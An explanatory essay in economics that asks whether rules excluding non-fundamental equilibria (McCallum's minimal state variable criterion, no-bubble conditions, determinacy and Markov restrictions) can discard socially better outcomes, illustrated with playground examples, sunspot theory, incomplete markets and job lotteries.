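# Whether excluding non-fundamental equilibria can discard socially better outcomes

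## What it means to exclude non-fundamental equilibria

In an equilibrium, everyone does what is best for them given what they expect, and those expectations turn out to be correct. Many models have more than one equilibrium, and economists often keep only those that depend only on fundamentals. Fundamentals are the things that affect payoffs directly, and not only because people expect them to: preferences, endowments (what people own to begin with), technology and policy. A fundamentals-only rule is any rule that excludes equilibria that depend on something else. Such a rule is convenient for getting a single prediction from a model, but people are not necessarily better off in the equilibrium it keeps than in the ones it discards.

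A school playground is enough to show most of the ideas. Half the children bring two biscuits on odd days and none on even days, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody trusts a promise to return a biscuit tomorrow. Some of the children own football stickers that no one cares to look at. If every child expects a sticker to buy a biscuit tomorrow, it makes sense to give up a spare biscuit for one today, and so stickers do buy biscuits. If every child expects stickers to buy nothing, nobody parts with a biscuit, and stickers buy nothing. Both expectations are self-fulfilling and both situations are equilibria, although the biscuits, the appetites and the stickers are the same in each. (New pupils keep arriving, so there is no last day on which somebody knowingly ends up with useless paper.)

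Suppose the children share a superstition that everyone will stop accepting stickers on the day the hall clock stops. While the clock runs, a child who will be hungry tomorrow still does well to accept a sticker, provided the clock is unlikely to stop overnight. When it does stop, everyone refuses stickers and is right to do so. Economists call an event like the clock stopping a sunspot, meaning a random event that affects no one's payoffs directly but changes outcomes because people expect it to. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that the name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who seriously tried to trace the business cycle to activity on the sun. Solar activity that spoiled a harvest would be an ordinary fundamental, because it would affect payoffs directly.

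*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) makes the idea exact. In its model, people's endowments and tastes are the same whether or not sunspots occur, and sunspots "matter" if at least one person's consumption depends on whether they occur. The paper constructs an economy that has exactly one equilibrium without sunspots and at least one further equilibrium in which sunspots matter. Excluding sunspots can therefore exclude more than random selection among equilibria that would exist without them.

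The sticker is also a bubble while it buys biscuits, because a bubble is the part of an asset's price that exceeds the discounted value of its future payoffs, and a sticker has no payoffs. If the children would all rather eat one biscuit every day than two and then none, everyone gains when stickers circulate, and a rule against bubbles would exclude that better outcome. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement. Where outcomes are random, they usually judge it by expected utility, which is the average of the values a person puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

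At least four versions of the fundamentals-only rule are in use, and not all of them are rules against bubbles. They exclude different equilibria in the same economy.

### No extraneous variables

The macroeconomist Bennett McCallum set out the best-known way to exclude non-fundamental equilibria in *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (1981). In these models, people's forecasts are the ones the model itself implies, given what they know. Each forecast uses a list of variables. The list is minimal if removing any variable, or group of variables, would leave no solution that holds for all admissible values of the model's parameters. The minimal state variable (MSV) solution is the one that uses a minimal list.

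McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, illustrates this with the money-demand equation of Phillip Cagan, in which people hold less money when they expect prices to rise faster:

$$m_t - p_t = \gamma + \alpha E_t \Delta p_{t+1} + \xi_t, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

Here $m_t$ and $p_t$ are the logarithms of the money stock and the price level, $\Delta p_{t+1}$ is next period's inflation, $E_t$ marks an expectation formed today, and $\xi_t$ is a shift in the demand for money whose change from one period to the next, $u_t$, nobody can predict. In the simplest case the money stock grows at a constant rate $\mu_0$. Subtracting last period's equation from this period's gives

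$$\mu_0 = \Delta p_t + \alpha E_t \Delta p_{t+1} - \alpha E_{t-1} \Delta p_t + u_t.$$

Apart from inflation and expected inflation, this equation contains only a constant and $u_t$, so we can try a solution that uses only those two terms, $\Delta p_t = \pi_0 + \pi_2 u_t$. Expected inflation is then always $\pi_0$, the two expectation terms cancel, and matching the remaining terms gives $\pi_0 = \mu_0$ and $\pi_2 = -1$. The MSV solution is therefore $\Delta p_t = \mu_0 - u_t$, which means inflation equals money growth, less a one-off drop whenever people suddenly want to hold more money.

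This is not the only solution. If people's forecasts also depend on last period's inflation, matching terms in the same way allows the coefficient on that variable to be either zero or $(\alpha - 1)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = -4$, a value McCallum uses for illustration, the second coefficient is 1.25. Suppose money grows at 2 per cent a period, there are no shocks, and everyone comes to expect inflation of 3 per cent. Inflation is then 3 per cent, next period 3.25, then about 3.56, and ten periods after the start it is above 11, although money still grows at 2 per cent and nobody has ever made a wrong forecast. Expecting higher inflation makes people hold less money, which pushes up prices today, and their decision is justified only if inflation is faster still tomorrow. Each starting point gives a different path, so there are infinitely many. Last period's inflation is extraneous in all of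 them, since it affects this period's inflation only because everyone expects it to.

The clause about "all admissible parameter values" matters in less simple cases. If the central bank sets money growth in response to past inflation, then past inflation belongs on the minimal list, and there are again two possible coefficients for it. McCallum keeps the coefficient that falls to zero as the policy response falls to zero, because with no response the variable would drop off the list. In linear models this makes the MSV solution unique by construction. He calls all the others bubble solutions, a broader use of "bubble" than in asset pricing.

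### No bubbles

The asset-pricing version of the rule requires every price to equal discounted payoffs. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, give the standard accounting. An asset pays a dividend $D_t$ and trades at a price $P_t$, and $q_t$ is the value today of one unit of consumption at date $t$. If nobody can make a sure profit by buying in one period and selling in the next, then $q_t P_t = q_{t+1}(P_{t+1} + D_{t+1})$. Applying this over and over, from date 0 up to some later date $T$, gives

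$$P_0 = (q_1 D_1 + q_2 D_2 + \cdots + q_T D_T) + q_T P_T.$$

As $T$ goes to infinity, the sum in brackets approaches the fundamental value. The last term is today's value of the resale price at date $T$, and if it does not shrink to zero, the asset carries a bubble. For an asset without dividends (the sticker, or paper money), the sum is zero and the whole price is a bubble. Models of such assets always have another equilibrium in which the price is zero, so the rule can select that one.

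If the asset pays dividends, excluding non-fundamental equilibria may leave no equilibrium at all. In the simplest of Hirano and Toda's examples, each generation lives for two periods, receives an endowment $a_t$ only when young, and wants to save a fixed share $\beta$ of it for old age. The asset is the only way to save, so the only equilibrium price is $\beta a_t$. Suppose $\beta = 1/2$, the dividend is 1 every period, and the endowment starts at 1 and doubles with each generation. The initial price is then 0.5, of which discounted dividends account for only about 0.40. The rest is a bubble, and its share of the price grows over time. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) shows more generally that the fundamental share of a bubbly, dividend-paying asset's price falls steadily towards zero.

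Hirano and Toda's theorem covers a broad class of such economies, in which dividends grow more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate that would prevail if people could not trade the asset. Suppose the asset's price in such an economy equaled the sum of its discounted dividends. The price would grow only as fast as dividends and become negligible relative to people's incomes. Savers would be left almost as if the asset did not exist, so the interest rate would fall below the growth rate of dividends. The discounted dividends would then add up to infinity, which no price can equal, so all equilibria must have bubbles.

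Ruling out bubbles and allowing only fundamentals to affect prices can give different results. In the two-period example, the price depends on endowments and a taste for saving, with no extraneous variable, and the equilibrium is unique. McCallum's test gives no reason to reject this equilibrium, but the no-bubble rule rejects it, which leaves the example with no equilibrium.

### Only locally unique equilibria

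A determinate equilibrium is one with no other equilibrium path arbitrarily close to it. Economists care about determinacy because, as Farmer (2019) explains in *The Indeterminacy School in Macroeconomics*, they can usefully say what happens to the price of wheat when demand rises only if the equilibrium price is isolated from others. Determinacy is weaker than uniqueness. A market with three well-separated equilibrium prices has three determinate equilibria, and the rule excludes none of them.

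The criterion can also exclude every solution. Gauthier (2003) describes it as ruling out any solution that has another one arbitrarily close by, so when a whole continuum of paths converges on the same steady state, every path in it fails. McCallum's rule would still choose one. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003) add that the usual practice of keeping only non-explosive paths also fails to select one here, since too many qualify, and that McCallum meant his criterion to apply in this case too. By contrast, *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that the MSV technique closely resembles the ordinary stability conditions and fails when they fail.

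How often the problem arises depends on the model. Farmer notes that with finitely many goods and people, equilibria are isolated except in rare cases. In overlapping-generations models, where new people keep arriving and old ones die, continua of equilibria are common. He reports one such model, with people who live for 62 periods and have incomes matched to American data, in which the steady state with valued money is indeterminate. His remedy is to count beliefs as a fundamental, along with preferences, endowments and technology. That would repair the prediction, but it would leave a fundamentals-only rule with very little to exclude.

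### No payoff-irrelevant history

In game theory, the corresponding restriction is to Markov equilibria, in which behaviour depends on the past only through what still affects payoffs. Two fishers sharing a lake may respond to last year's overfishing only through its effect on the number of fish left, so neither may fish harder this year just to punish the other. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives a general definition. It sorts histories into the broadest groups such that, if everyone else behaves the same way after every history in a group, each player also faces the same decision after every history in it. A Markov strategy may depend only on which group the history belongs to.

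Their objection to non-Markov strategies is close to McCallum's. Markov strategies involve no "bootstrapping", in which each player responds to a variable only because the others do. They accept that bootstrap behaviour is interesting too, and claim only that its opposite deserves equal study. Requiring Markov strategies still excludes many outcomes, because strategies that punish past conduct greatly enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes, as Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) observe in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*.

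### Why economists wanted such rules

Economists sought to exclude non-fundamental equilibria because some models had infinitely many solutions. By 1981 some economists had decided that this made rational expectations nearly useless as a hypothesis; McCallum quotes three French econometricians as saying that it did not yet have "the status of a theory". He replied that the problem has little to do with rationality. He took the older hypothesis of adaptive expectations, in which people revise their forecasts by some fraction of their last error, and added an arbitrary extra term. This model also had infinitely many solutions, and in a sense more of them, because nothing required the forecasts to come true. Any dynamic model with expectations has this problem if it allows extraneous terms. Economists have to choose among the solutions to get usable predictions, and McCallum offered a systematic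 way to do so. Maskin and Tirole give similar practical reasons for the Markov restriction, which leaves fewer equilibria, sharpens predictions and reduces the number of parameters to estimate from data.

McCallum's 1999 paper also presents the MSV criterion as the basis for an empirical hypothesis that actual market outcomes are generally free of bubbles. His support for it there is thin, because it shows only that counting solutions cannot refute the hypothesis. In the Cagan example, the bubble-free value is one of two possible values for the coefficient on past inflation, but one of infinitely many for the starting rate of inflation. McCallum argues that the hypothesis is plausible because nobody knows which way of counting is relevant.

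Later, better arguments rely on players' limited memory. Bhaskar and colleagues study games in which players move one at a time, all but perhaps one of them have short lives and limited knowledge of the past, and each has small private reasons for preferring one action to another. Those reasons almost always leave a player with a single best action. So a player will respond to a payoff-irrelevant event only if some later player will too, and that player will respond only if a still later one will, and so on forever. Limited memory makes this impossible, because players eventually no longer know about the event, so only Markov equilibria survive. The argument fails when players move simultaneously, since two players can then respond to the event because each expects the other to. In monetary economics, Angeletos and Lian (2023), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, find that small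 frictions in social memory and in coordination over time can reduce the multiple possible paths for inflation and output to one.

Woodford (1987) had argued the other side in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*. If people learn from experience whether a sunspot helps to predict inflation, and enough of them watch the same one, the steady state can be unstable while sunspot equilibria are stable. He also gave an example of what an economist might miss by assuming such equilibria away. A central bank that compares only steady states concludes that slower money growth is better, down to a lower limit. But slow money growth is often what makes sunspot equilibria possible, and people can be worse off in one of those than in the steady state with faster money growth. An analyst who excluded sunspot equilibria would therefore recommend the policy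 that makes this worse, non-fundamental outcome possible.

### From classification to recommendation

None of these reasons concerns welfare. McCallum calls his criterion a classification scheme for positive science, which describes what happens rather than what should happen. The criterion picks out the solution that uses no extraneous variables, so that researchers can concentrate on that solution or test whether markets conform to it. In 1981 he conceded that the criterion had no obvious rationale in terms of people maximising their utility, and that it would be inappropriate in a study of whether bubbles exist.

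McCallum's objections to an earlier proposal show the distinction most clearly. The model in Taylor (1977), *Conditions for Unique Solutions in Stochastic Macroeconomic Models with Rational Expectations*, had many possible price distributions, each with finite variance. One proposed way to choose among them was to select the one with the smallest variance. McCallum objected that most models have several variables of interest, and the solution that minimizes the variance of one may not minimize the variance of another. He also objected that low variance is a "social desideratum", something good for everyone together that no single person's choice can bring about. People in the model have no incentive to choose the lowest-variance path, so there is no reason to expect them to follow it.

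That objection also applies to the MSV solution, since a person who believes that everyone else is reacting to last period's inflation does best to react to it as well. McCallum can withstand it because he claims only to identify the solution that is free of extraneous variables, and conjectures that real markets follow it. Someone who uses the same rule to decide which equilibrium a society ought to aim for no longer has that defence, and needs a separate argument that the excluded equilibria are worse. They may well be worse in the Cagan example, since few people want runaway inflation, but in the playground example the excluded equilibrium is the better one, with biscuits every day.

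Forecasters who speak in public face the same choice. The reaction function $f$ maps an announced forecast $x$ to the outcome that follows, $f(x)$. A self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point, $f(x) = x$, meaning that it is correct once announced. The baseline is what would happen if the forecaster announced nothing. The blog post *Making Sense of Rational Expectations* (2016) reproduces a passage in which John Muth, who formulated the rational expectations hypothesis, held that a public prediction has no substantial effect on the economy unless it draws on inside information. That is reasonable if there is one equilibrium and people already expect it. But "stickers will buy biscuits tomorrow" and "stickers will buy nothing tomorrow" are both self-fulfilling, and someone trusted in the playground could bring about either outcome by announcing it. A scheme for classifying solutions does not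 settle whether a forecaster, human or AI, may take account of which outcome is better, because that is a question about conduct.

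## When excluding sunspots costs nothing

The case for excluding sunspot equilibria is strongest in a convex economy, where any average of two feasible consumption or production plans is also feasible and people prefer averages to extremes. In such an economy, anyone whose consumption varies with sunspots would rather have their average consumption across sunspot states, and the economy can supply it. With complete markets that everyone can use, sunspot equilibria do not exist, so a rule against them discards nothing.

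### The averaging argument

Suppose Ann and Ben share ten biscuits a day. If the hall clock is running, Ann gets nine and Ben gets one. If it has stopped, the split is reversed. Both events are equally likely, and each child values $c$ biscuits at $\sqrt{c}$, so each has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{9}=2$. Splitting the ten biscuits equally, whatever the clock does, would give each child $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.236$. Each child would prefer any certain amount above four biscuits to the gamble.

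The general proof has the same form. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability of sunspot state $s$, let $x_h(s)$ be what person $h$ consumes in that state, and let $W$ be the total available. $W$ is the same in every state, because sunspots do not affect endowments. Now give each person their mean consumption in every state:

$$\bar{x}_h = \sum_s \pi(s)\,x_h(s).$$

This is feasible, because the means add up to no more than the total:

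$$\sum_h \bar{x}_h = \sum_s \pi(s) \sum_h x_h(s) \le \sum_s \pi(s)\,W = W.$$

If the economy also produces goods, convexity means that it can carry out the average of its production plans too. Anyone averse to risk strictly prefers a certain $\bar{x}_h$ to a gamble with that mean, and people whose consumption never varied keep what they had. The change is a Pareto improvement, so an allocation that varies with sunspots is never Pareto optimal in a convex economy. (The argument breaks down for indivisible goods, since half a bicycle is no use to anybody.)

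The proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If Ann is 90 per cent sure that the clock will run and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will stop, each expects 8.2 biscuits, but no division of ten biscuits gives both children that many.

So far we know only that a better allocation exists, and people might not be able to reach it by trading. Cass and Shell proved that sunspots cannot matter if people share the same beliefs, markets are complete and everyone can trade in them. Complete markets here let people trade biscuits in advance for delivery in a particular sunspot state. Let $p$ be the price of a biscuit delivered only if the clock runs, and $q$ the price of one delivered only if it stops. Ann's plan costs $9p+q$, Ben's costs $p+9q$, and a steady five costs $5p+5q$. If $p$ is at least as high as $q$, Ann can afford the steady five and prefers it. If $q$ is higher, the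 same is true of Ben. At any prices, at least one of them would abandon the plan, so it cannot be an equilibrium. Woodford uses the same reasoning for economies with many goods and people.

Moreover, every equilibrium of a convex economy without sunspots remains an equilibrium when people can observe sunspots, as Shell and Wright (1993) point out in *Indivisibilities, lotteries, and sunspot equilibria*. An economist who ignores sunspots under these conditions therefore finds the correct set of equilibria.

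### What lets sunspots in

The conditions are demanding. Shell observes that any departure from them could let sunspots matter. The main ones are:

- People disagree about the probabilities. In that case sunspots are bound to matter, because Ann and Ben will want to bet with each other.
- Some people cannot trade in time. Nobody can buy insurance against an event that happens before they are born.
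- Some markets are missing, so that people can insure against some events and not others.
- The economy has no last date and new people keep arriving, as in the playground.
- Some traders are large enough to influence prices.
- Goods, preferences or technology are not convex.

Shell and Wright add limits on people's access to cash, and mention an example with private information.

Sunspot equilibria may be absent even when a condition for ruling them out fails. Shell cites work in which a few well-chosen options prevent sunspot equilibria in an economy with many sunspot states and incomplete markets. In *Market Participation and Sunspot Equilibria*, Balasko, Cass and Shell (1995) find none when people's endowments are close to a Pareto-optimal allocation. If nobody can trade in securities, sunspot equilibria exist only when the economy has more than one sunspot-free equilibrium.

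Restricted participation also makes welfare harder to judge. Suppose pupils who enrol while the clock is running get nine biscuits, and those who enrol after it has stopped get one. Giving every pupil the average of five would raise a pupil's expected utility as calculated before anyone looks at the clock. But no pupil makes a decision before knowing which group they are in, and a pupil with nine biscuits would lose four. Cass and Shell therefore find that sunspot equilibria of this kind are inefficient by the usual standard but Pareto optimal by a weaker one, which treats a person born in one sunspot state and the same person born in another as two different people.

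Woodford argues that in the standard overlapping-generations model, nobody can profit by opening the missing markets that would remove the sunspot equilibria. Removing them would require insurance against being born in a bad sunspot state, and nobody can sell a policy to the unborn. Markets that open after people are born leave all the model's sunspot equilibria in place.

New markets do help in some models. *Trading on Sunspots* (Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov) takes a model with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and adds assets whose payoffs depend on a sunspot. Trade in those assets eliminates the equilibria in which disasters are very likely, which raises welfare. But some people may not want to use a new market. *Are Sunspots Inevitable?* (Prechac and Goenka, 2004) shows that one consumer may be worse off in the sunspot-free equilibrium than in any other, and so has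 no reason to trade the securities that would bring it about.

### Who gains when markets are incomplete

A loan between two people shows why that result, despite appearances, is consistent with the averaging argument. Kajii (2006), in *Welfare Gains and Losses in Sunspot Equilibria*, discusses an economy in which one person has 100 units of food this year and none next year, while the other has none this year and 100 next year. Both have logarithmic utility in each year and value the two years equally. The only asset is a loan repaid in a fixed amount of money, so the real value of the repayment depends on next year's price level.

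In the sunspot-free equilibrium, the first person lends 50 and gets 50 back, and both eat 50 each year. In another equilibrium, next year's price level depends on a sunspot, and the real repayment on the same loan is 62.5 or 25 with equal probability. The lender still lends 50, because with logarithmic utility the amount lent does not depend on the return. The borrower dislikes the risk and would borrow less at an average repayment of 50, so the average has to fall to 43.75.

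| | Food next year without sunspots | Food next year with sunspots | Certain amount worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 50 | 62.5 or 25 | about 40 |
| Borrower | 50 | 37.5 or 75 | about 53 |

The borrower gains because the cheaper loan more than makes up for the risk. The averaging argument still applies, because both would prefer a certain repayment of 43.75 to the gamble. But that repayment is not an equilibrium. The sunspot-free equilibrium has a repayment of 50, which the borrower likes less than the gamble. "Sunspots are inefficient" means that some feasible allocation is better for everyone, and that allocation need not be the sunspot-free equilibrium.

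Kajii's general result limits how far such gains can spread. In economies with one good and one money loan, the sunspot-free equilibrium is Pareto efficient, so a sunspot equilibrium always hurts somebody, and excluding sunspots never gives up a Pareto improvement. Small sunspot fluctuations around the sunspot-free equilibrium hurt either all the lenders or all the borrowers, and sometimes everybody. The gain to borrowers depends on the size of the loan and on prudence, which is the tendency to save more when the future is riskier. In a symmetric version of the example, where each person eats 50 a year, small fluctuations help the borrower only if the loan is larger than 25. If utility is quadratic, people have no prudence and everyone loses.

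That changes when fundamentals, such as harvests, are also uncertain and people cannot fully insure against the risk. The sunspot-free equilibrium is then usually inefficient, so a sunspot equilibrium could be better for everyone. Pietra (1993), in *Sunspot Equilibria and Efficiency in Economies with Incomplete Financial Markets*, constructed an economy in which some sunspot equilibria are better for everyone than some of the sunspot-free ones.

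Pietra (2004), in *Sunspots, indeterminacy and Pareto inefficiency in economies with incomplete markets*, gives a result that covers much more than a single constructed economy. It applies when assets pay in money, there are enough goods, and the number of people is more than two but less than the number of possible states tomorrow minus one. In all but exceptional economies of this kind, a sunspot-free equilibrium is worse for everyone than some sunspot equilibrium. If assets deliver goods instead, the result needs more goods and holds only where sunspot equilibria exist.

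Salto and Pietra (2011), in *Welfare and excess volatility of exchange rates*, study an economy with two currencies. People can use either currency freely, so nothing ties down the exchange rate between them, and it can vary with sunspots. This variation changes the real payoffs of existing assets and the risks that people can share by trading them. Salto and Pietra find that, generically, a sunspot-free equilibrium has sunspot equilibria near it that are better for everyone, with the same average exchange rate but a higher variance. Other nearby sunspot equilibria also have a higher variance but are worse for everyone, so welfare cannot be judged from volatility alone.

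The proof works roughly by counting targets and instruments. The targets are each person's utility and the average and variance of the exchange rate, and the instruments are the exchange rates in the different states. With $L$ goods and $S$ states of the fundamentals, the theorem covers between two and $(L-1)S-2$ people. Three goods and five states allow for at most eight people, which is a severe limit unless many people are alike. If there are no more than $S-2$ people (three, in this example), a similar result holds without sunspots, because an exchange rate that varies only with fundamentals supplies enough instruments. A ban on sunspots then need not rule out the improvement. With more people, the improvement may require the extra sunspot states.

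The averaging argument still holds. Averaging each person's consumption across sunspots, with the harvest held fixed, would make everyone even better off than in the sunspot equilibrium. But people generally cannot buy that average with the assets they have, and the sunspot-free equilibrium available to them may be worse than the sunspot equilibrium. These theorems also give no reason to expect that people will end up in one of the good sunspot equilibria.

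### Whether people could learn to follow a sunspot

Excluding a good equilibrium also does no harm if people could never have reached it. Another defence of the MSV solution, which has no extraneous variables, rests on this idea. Economists who study learning usually assume that people fit a simple equation to past data, as a statistician would, then act on its forecasts and refit it when new data arrive. A solution is learnable if this process leads people to it.

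Suppose that inflation this period equals 0.4 times the inflation people expect next period plus 0.4 times last period's inflation. People believe that inflation is always $b$ times its previous value, and make their forecasts before they see this period's figure. They therefore expect next period's inflation to be $b^2$ times last period's, and the true multiple turns out to be

$$0.4\,b^2 + 0.4.$$

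Two beliefs are self-fulfilling, $b=0.5$ and $b=2$, but only 0.5, the MSV solution, attracts nearby beliefs. If people start with a belief of 1, the data show 0.8. If they then believe 0.8, the data show about 0.66, and further revisions bring them towards 0.5. Even a belief of 1.9 eventually falls to 0.5, while a belief of 2.1 moves further and further from 2.

McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, argues that this pattern is typical. In most standard models, he says, people can learn the MSV solution but not its main rivals. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, who developed much of the theory of learning in macroeconomics, had stressed an example where the opposite is true. McCallum replies that the parameter values in their example make the model badly formulated, because they imply implausible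 discontinuities. In *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution Is E-Stable* (2002), he extends the claim to all well-formulated linear models. E-stability is closely related to learnability. How much this proves depends on whether one accepts his definition of "well formulated". Also, showing that people can learn the MSV solution does not by itself show that they cannot learn other solutions.

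*Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Woodford 1986, published in 1990) gives conditions under which people are certain to converge eventually on a sunspot equilibrium, even if they start out believing that sunspots make no significant difference. People in the model forecast inflation after each sunspot state from their record of past inflation after that state. If inflation happens to have been slightly higher after one state, they expect it to be higher the next time that state occurs. In a sufficiently responsive economy, acting on that expectation widens the gap, so the difference in their records grows.

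His result depends on how people forecast. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, found that if people can learn sunspots that take finitely many values, they can learn every other kind too, provided they write their forecasting equations in a particular form. So whether people can learn a sunspot equilibrium depends on the form of those equations as well as on fundamentals.

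Even if it seems unlikely that everyone would watch the same irrelevant event, Woodford suggests that they might watch a very small shock to fundamentals and respond to it out of all proportion. They would have a reason to watch it because it matters a little in every equilibrium, and learning can lead them away from the equilibrium with a small response and towards one with a large response. A rule that excludes only extraneous variables would still allow the large-response equilibrium, even though expectations cause almost all of its fluctuation.

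Learnability therefore supports exclusion only in some models. It also has no direct bearing on welfare, because people can learn a bad equilibrium as easily as a good one.

### Ruling out sunspots by policy

Central banks can choose policies under which sunspot equilibria do not exist, which goes further than leaving them out of a model. The usual aim in monetary economics is determinacy, which here means that the economy has only one non-explosive path.

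A simple version shows how an interest-rate rule can achieve this. Suppose the real interest rate is constant, so the nominal rate must rise one for one with expected inflation. The central bank raises the nominal rate by $\phi$ points for every point by which inflation exceeds its target. If $g_t$ is that excess, equilibrium requires

$$E_t\,g_{t+1} = \phi\,g_t.$$

With $\phi = 1.5$, inflation can be one point above target today only if people expect it to be 1.5 points above next period, then 2.25, and so on without limit. If we dismiss explosive paths, inflation must stay on target. With $\phi = 0.5$, an excess of one point shrinks to half a point and then a quarter. There are infinitely many such paths, and a sunspot can move the economy from one to another. This is why economists often advise central banks to raise interest rates by more than any rise in inflation.

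Determinacy and the MSV criterion usually select the same solution. McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, shows that they always do in simple models with one variable. But he constructs two-variable models in which the MSV solution explodes and a different solution is the only stable one. In those models, a central bank that aims for determinacy would not be aiming for the MSV solution. McCallum suggests using learnability to decide which solution would occur.

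Determinacy may not be enough to prevent fluctuations driven by beliefs, either. *Statistical sunspots* (Branch, McGough and Zhu, 2022) finds that such fluctuations can persist in economies with only one rational expectations equilibrium when people cannot observe some of the relevant variables and so forecast with a slightly wrong model.

Removing sunspots can also have drawbacks. Shell describes an overlapping-generations model in which the government keeps prices on a target path by standing ready to exchange money for interest-bearing assets. This policy makes the economy immune to sunspots but causes substantial inefficiency, more than some policies that allow sunspots. He also mentions a model in which a government concerned about inequality may accept some sunspot volatility to redistribute income. In the loan example, a central bank that stabilised the price level would make the lender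 better off and the borrower worse off.

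## Random signals that share out indivisible goods and jobs

Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of a bicycle and nothing else. Neither can buy the other's half, because neither has anything to pay with. So nobody rides, and both children have a utility of zero. Shell and Wright use an example like this to show that a sunspot can make everyone better off.

Suppose the children can make trades that depend on whether the hall clock is running tomorrow, which has a 50% chance. Ann promises Ben her half of the bicycle if the clock has stopped, and Ben promises Ann his half if it is running. Each child now has an even chance of getting the whole bicycle, so each has an expected utility of half its value. This is a Pareto improvement on zero. Giving each child their average consumption instead would not improve on it, because that average is half a bicycle, which is worth nothing to them.

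Unlike in the sticker example, the clock matters here because the children wrote it into a contract. It is still a sunspot because it changes neither the bicycle nor how much anyone wants it.

### Why the odds have to be even

Let $p$ be the price of a bicycle delivered if the clock is running, and $q$ the price of one delivered if it has stopped, scaled so that $p+q=1$. Each child owns half a bicycle in each state, so each has $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$ to spend.

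If $p$ is below one half, $q$ is above it, so each child can afford the bicycle only when the clock is running. Both try to buy it in that state, but there is only one. If $p$ is above one half, they clash over the other state. An equilibrium therefore requires $p=q=\tfrac12$, at which each child can afford to ride in either state but not in both. Both pick the likelier state unless the two are equally likely. If the clock had a 60 per cent chance of running, both would pick that state and there would be no equilibrium.

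The outcome without the signal is not an equilibrium either, although it would be in a convex economy. Whatever the prices, a ride in at least one state costs one half or less, so each child can afford to ride in some state and prefers that to never riding. Excluding sunspot equilibria from this economy therefore leaves no equilibrium, unless one also forbids trades that depend on the clock.

Larger groups need more states. If ten children each own 0.4 of a bicycle, they have four bicycles among them, or two for every five children. Shell and Wright's construction uses five equally likely states. Each child rides in two of them, and four children ride in each state.

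The choice of signal affects who gains as well as whether anyone does. Suppose Ann owns a tenth of the bicycle and Ben owns the rest. With two equally likely states, there is an equilibrium in which a bicycle costs 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in the other. Ann can afford only the cheap state. Ben can afford either, has no reason to prefer one, and takes the expensive one. Each rides half the time, although Ben started with nine times as much. This equilibrium also exists if Ann's state is less likely than Ben's, so even odds are not always necessary when people own different amounts. If the signal can take a continuous range of values, such as the exact moment the clock stops, the children can buy events of any probability, and Ann rides with probability 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.9.

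The bicycle example compares the sunspot only with leaving the bicycle in halves, which is worse than giving the whole bicycle to Ann. Shell and Wright therefore add a divisible good. Suppose Ann and Ben each own half a cake and half a bicycle, and value a share $x$ of the cake at $\sqrt{x}$ and a bicycle at 1. Without a signal, one takes the whole cake and the other the bicycle, and each has a utility of 1. No arrangement without randomness could make one child better off without hurting the other. But if each keeps half the cake and they use the clock to decide who gets the bicycle, each has an expected utility of $\sqrt{0.5}+0.5\approx1.21$.

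### Job lotteries

Jobs can be indivisible too, when people must work either full time or not at all. In *Indivisible labor, lotteries and equilibrium* (1988), Richard Rogerson showed that the best arrangement in such an economy involves using lotteries to decide who works and what people consume.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each bake for a whole day, which produces 16 biscuits, or not bake at all. Each gets utility $\sqrt{c}$ from $c$ biscuits, and a day of baking lowers the baker's utility by 3. Each therefore ends up with $\sqrt{16}-3=1$ if both bake and zero if neither does. If they trade without a signal, both bake.

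It would not help simply to tell Ben to stay at home. He would need at least one biscuit from Ann to be as well off as before, and Ann, with 15 biscuits at most, would have a utility of about 0.87. But suppose they draw lots for who bakes and share the 16 biscuits equally. Each then has an expected utility of

$$\sqrt{8}-\tfrac12\times 3\approx 1.33.$$

The lottery works because it separates eating from working. Each extra biscuit is worth less than the one before, so the second batch of 16 adds less to the children's utility than baking it takes away. Each child would like to work half a day for half the biscuits. Half-days aren't possible, but a half chance of working a whole day is the same burden on average. With more people, the best share to put to work in this example is four ninths, which is only slightly better than a half.

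Shell and Wright show how a market can produce this result without anybody selling lottery tickets. People sell their labour and buy biscuits for delivery in particular sunspot states. In the example, the two states are equally likely and have the same wage and biscuit price. Planning to work in neither state gives a payoff of zero, working in both gives 1, and working in one while spreading the earnings over both gives 1.33, so everyone chooses to work in one. Nobody minds which state they work in, so half can work in one and half in the other, with eight biscuits per person in both states.

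The common signal also coordinates people, which separate lotteries do not. Rogerson's model has a continuum of people, so if each has a 50 per cent chance of working, half of them work. But if Ann and Ben each tossed their own coin, a quarter of the time neither would bake and there would be nothing to eat, and a quarter of the time both would bake. Even if they shared whatever they had, their expected utility would be about 0.91, lower than if both always baked.

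Job lotteries with full insurance are rarely seen in practice. In *A Labor Supply Elasticity Accord?*, Ljungqvist and Sargent report three critics' complaint that the mechanism "strains credibility" and does not fit individual employment histories. Ljungqvist and Sargent's alternative keeps jobs indivisible but lets each person choose what fraction of their life to work, saving or borrowing to even out consumption. When people discount the future at the market rate of interest, that fraction equals the share of people the lottery would put to work.

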